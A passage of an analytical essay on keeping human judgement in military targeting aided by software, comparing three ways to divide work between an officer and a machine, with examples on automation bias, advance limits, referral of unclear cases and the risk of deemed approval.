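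All these studies used questions with a correct answer, but researchers can test whether a recommendation determines the decision even without one. In a hypothetical test, 200 officers read about the same attack. Half of them, chosen at random, see a software recommendation that calls the attack proportionate, and the rest see one that calls it excessive. If 80 per cent of the first group and 35 per cent of the second approve the attack, the recommendation has changed the verdicts of at least 45 per cent of the officers, whichever verdict is right. An army that found such a gap could hardly claim that its officers were judging proportionality themselves.

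### Three divisions of labour

A law that requires human judgement still lets armies divide the work between people and machines in several ways. Suppose software detects 1,000 vehicles in one day that might be military lorries, and one officer has six hours to deal with them. She could weigh every case using facts the machine supplies, set limits in the morning and let the machine apply them, or decide only the unclear cases, say a tenth of the total.

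| Division of labour | Cases the officer sees | Time available | Mistakes she is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine supplies facts and she weighs | 1,000 | 22 seconds each | Wrong facts that look plausible |
| She sets limits in advance | None | Six hours for the limits | Changes after she has set them |
| The machine refers unclear cases | 100 | 3 minutes 36 seconds each | Cases that the machine wrongly treats as clear |

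Having her weigh every case seems to reserve the most for a person, provided she has enough time. It also avoids the kind of software that Woodcock criticises, which recommends a verdict on proportionality. At 22 seconds a case she can do little weighing, but with 20 planned attacks a day she would have 18 minutes for each and could ask how old the pictures were. Automation bias could still distort her view of the facts. If the screen shows two civilians and there are nine, she may weigh carefully and still reach the wrong verdict. The designers could show her a range and the underlying images instead of a single figure, and could ask for her own estimate before revealing the machine's. These steps would take time, which is a reason to divide the work this way only where the pace of attacks allows it.

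Setting limits in advance lets her think without time pressure or a recommendation in front of her. Such limits also fit American policy and the measures in the December draft, which include caps on the area, duration and number of attacks. Capping the number of attacks answers one objection to a ceiling on civilian deaths. If she allows at most two expected deaths in each attack and no more than four attacks, she has accepted up to eight expected deaths, and she can ask whether destroying four lorries would justify that total.

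A time limit deals with some of the changes she can't foresee. If unnoticed changes are as frequent as in the earlier example, her verdict has an 81 per cent chance of still being right after two hours, compared with 53 per cent after six. Software could also update some of the limits. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes that software check each act of an AI agent against machine-readable legal instruments that reflect the law in force at that moment. This could prevent a drone from following a rule that the government had repealed overnight, but it would not by itself detect that a family had stopped beside the lorry.

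If only the unclear cases are referred to the officer, he or she has ten times as long for each as when weighing all of them. German tax and social law already works roughly like this. Guckelberger explains in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (2024) that authorities may fully automate a decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. In tax law, one such reason is that the taxpayer has filled in a field of the return meant for unusual circumstances.

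Such a system depends on the machine or the person affected flagging unusual cases. A drone that mistakes a farm lorry for a military one with 99 per cent confidence will not refer the case, and the farmer has no way to flag it. If the machine is wrong in 2 per cent of the 900 cases it treats as clear, 18 mistakes never reach the officer. German tax offices also have to select some returns at random for officials to examine, and she could do the same. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 18 mistakes, she would need to check about 140 of the 900 cases. Her time for each case would then fall from 216 seconds to 90, and she would still have to recognise the mistake.

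The designers also have to decide what the system does if nobody answers a referral. A tax return can wait for days, but a lorry targeted by a drone may be out of range in a minute. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that can't complete an attack within its limits has to stop or obtain further input from its operator. A drone that attacked whenever the officer failed to object in time would be applying the rule of deemed approval to a killing. She could be answering another referral when the deadline passed, and the log would still show that the case had gone to a person.
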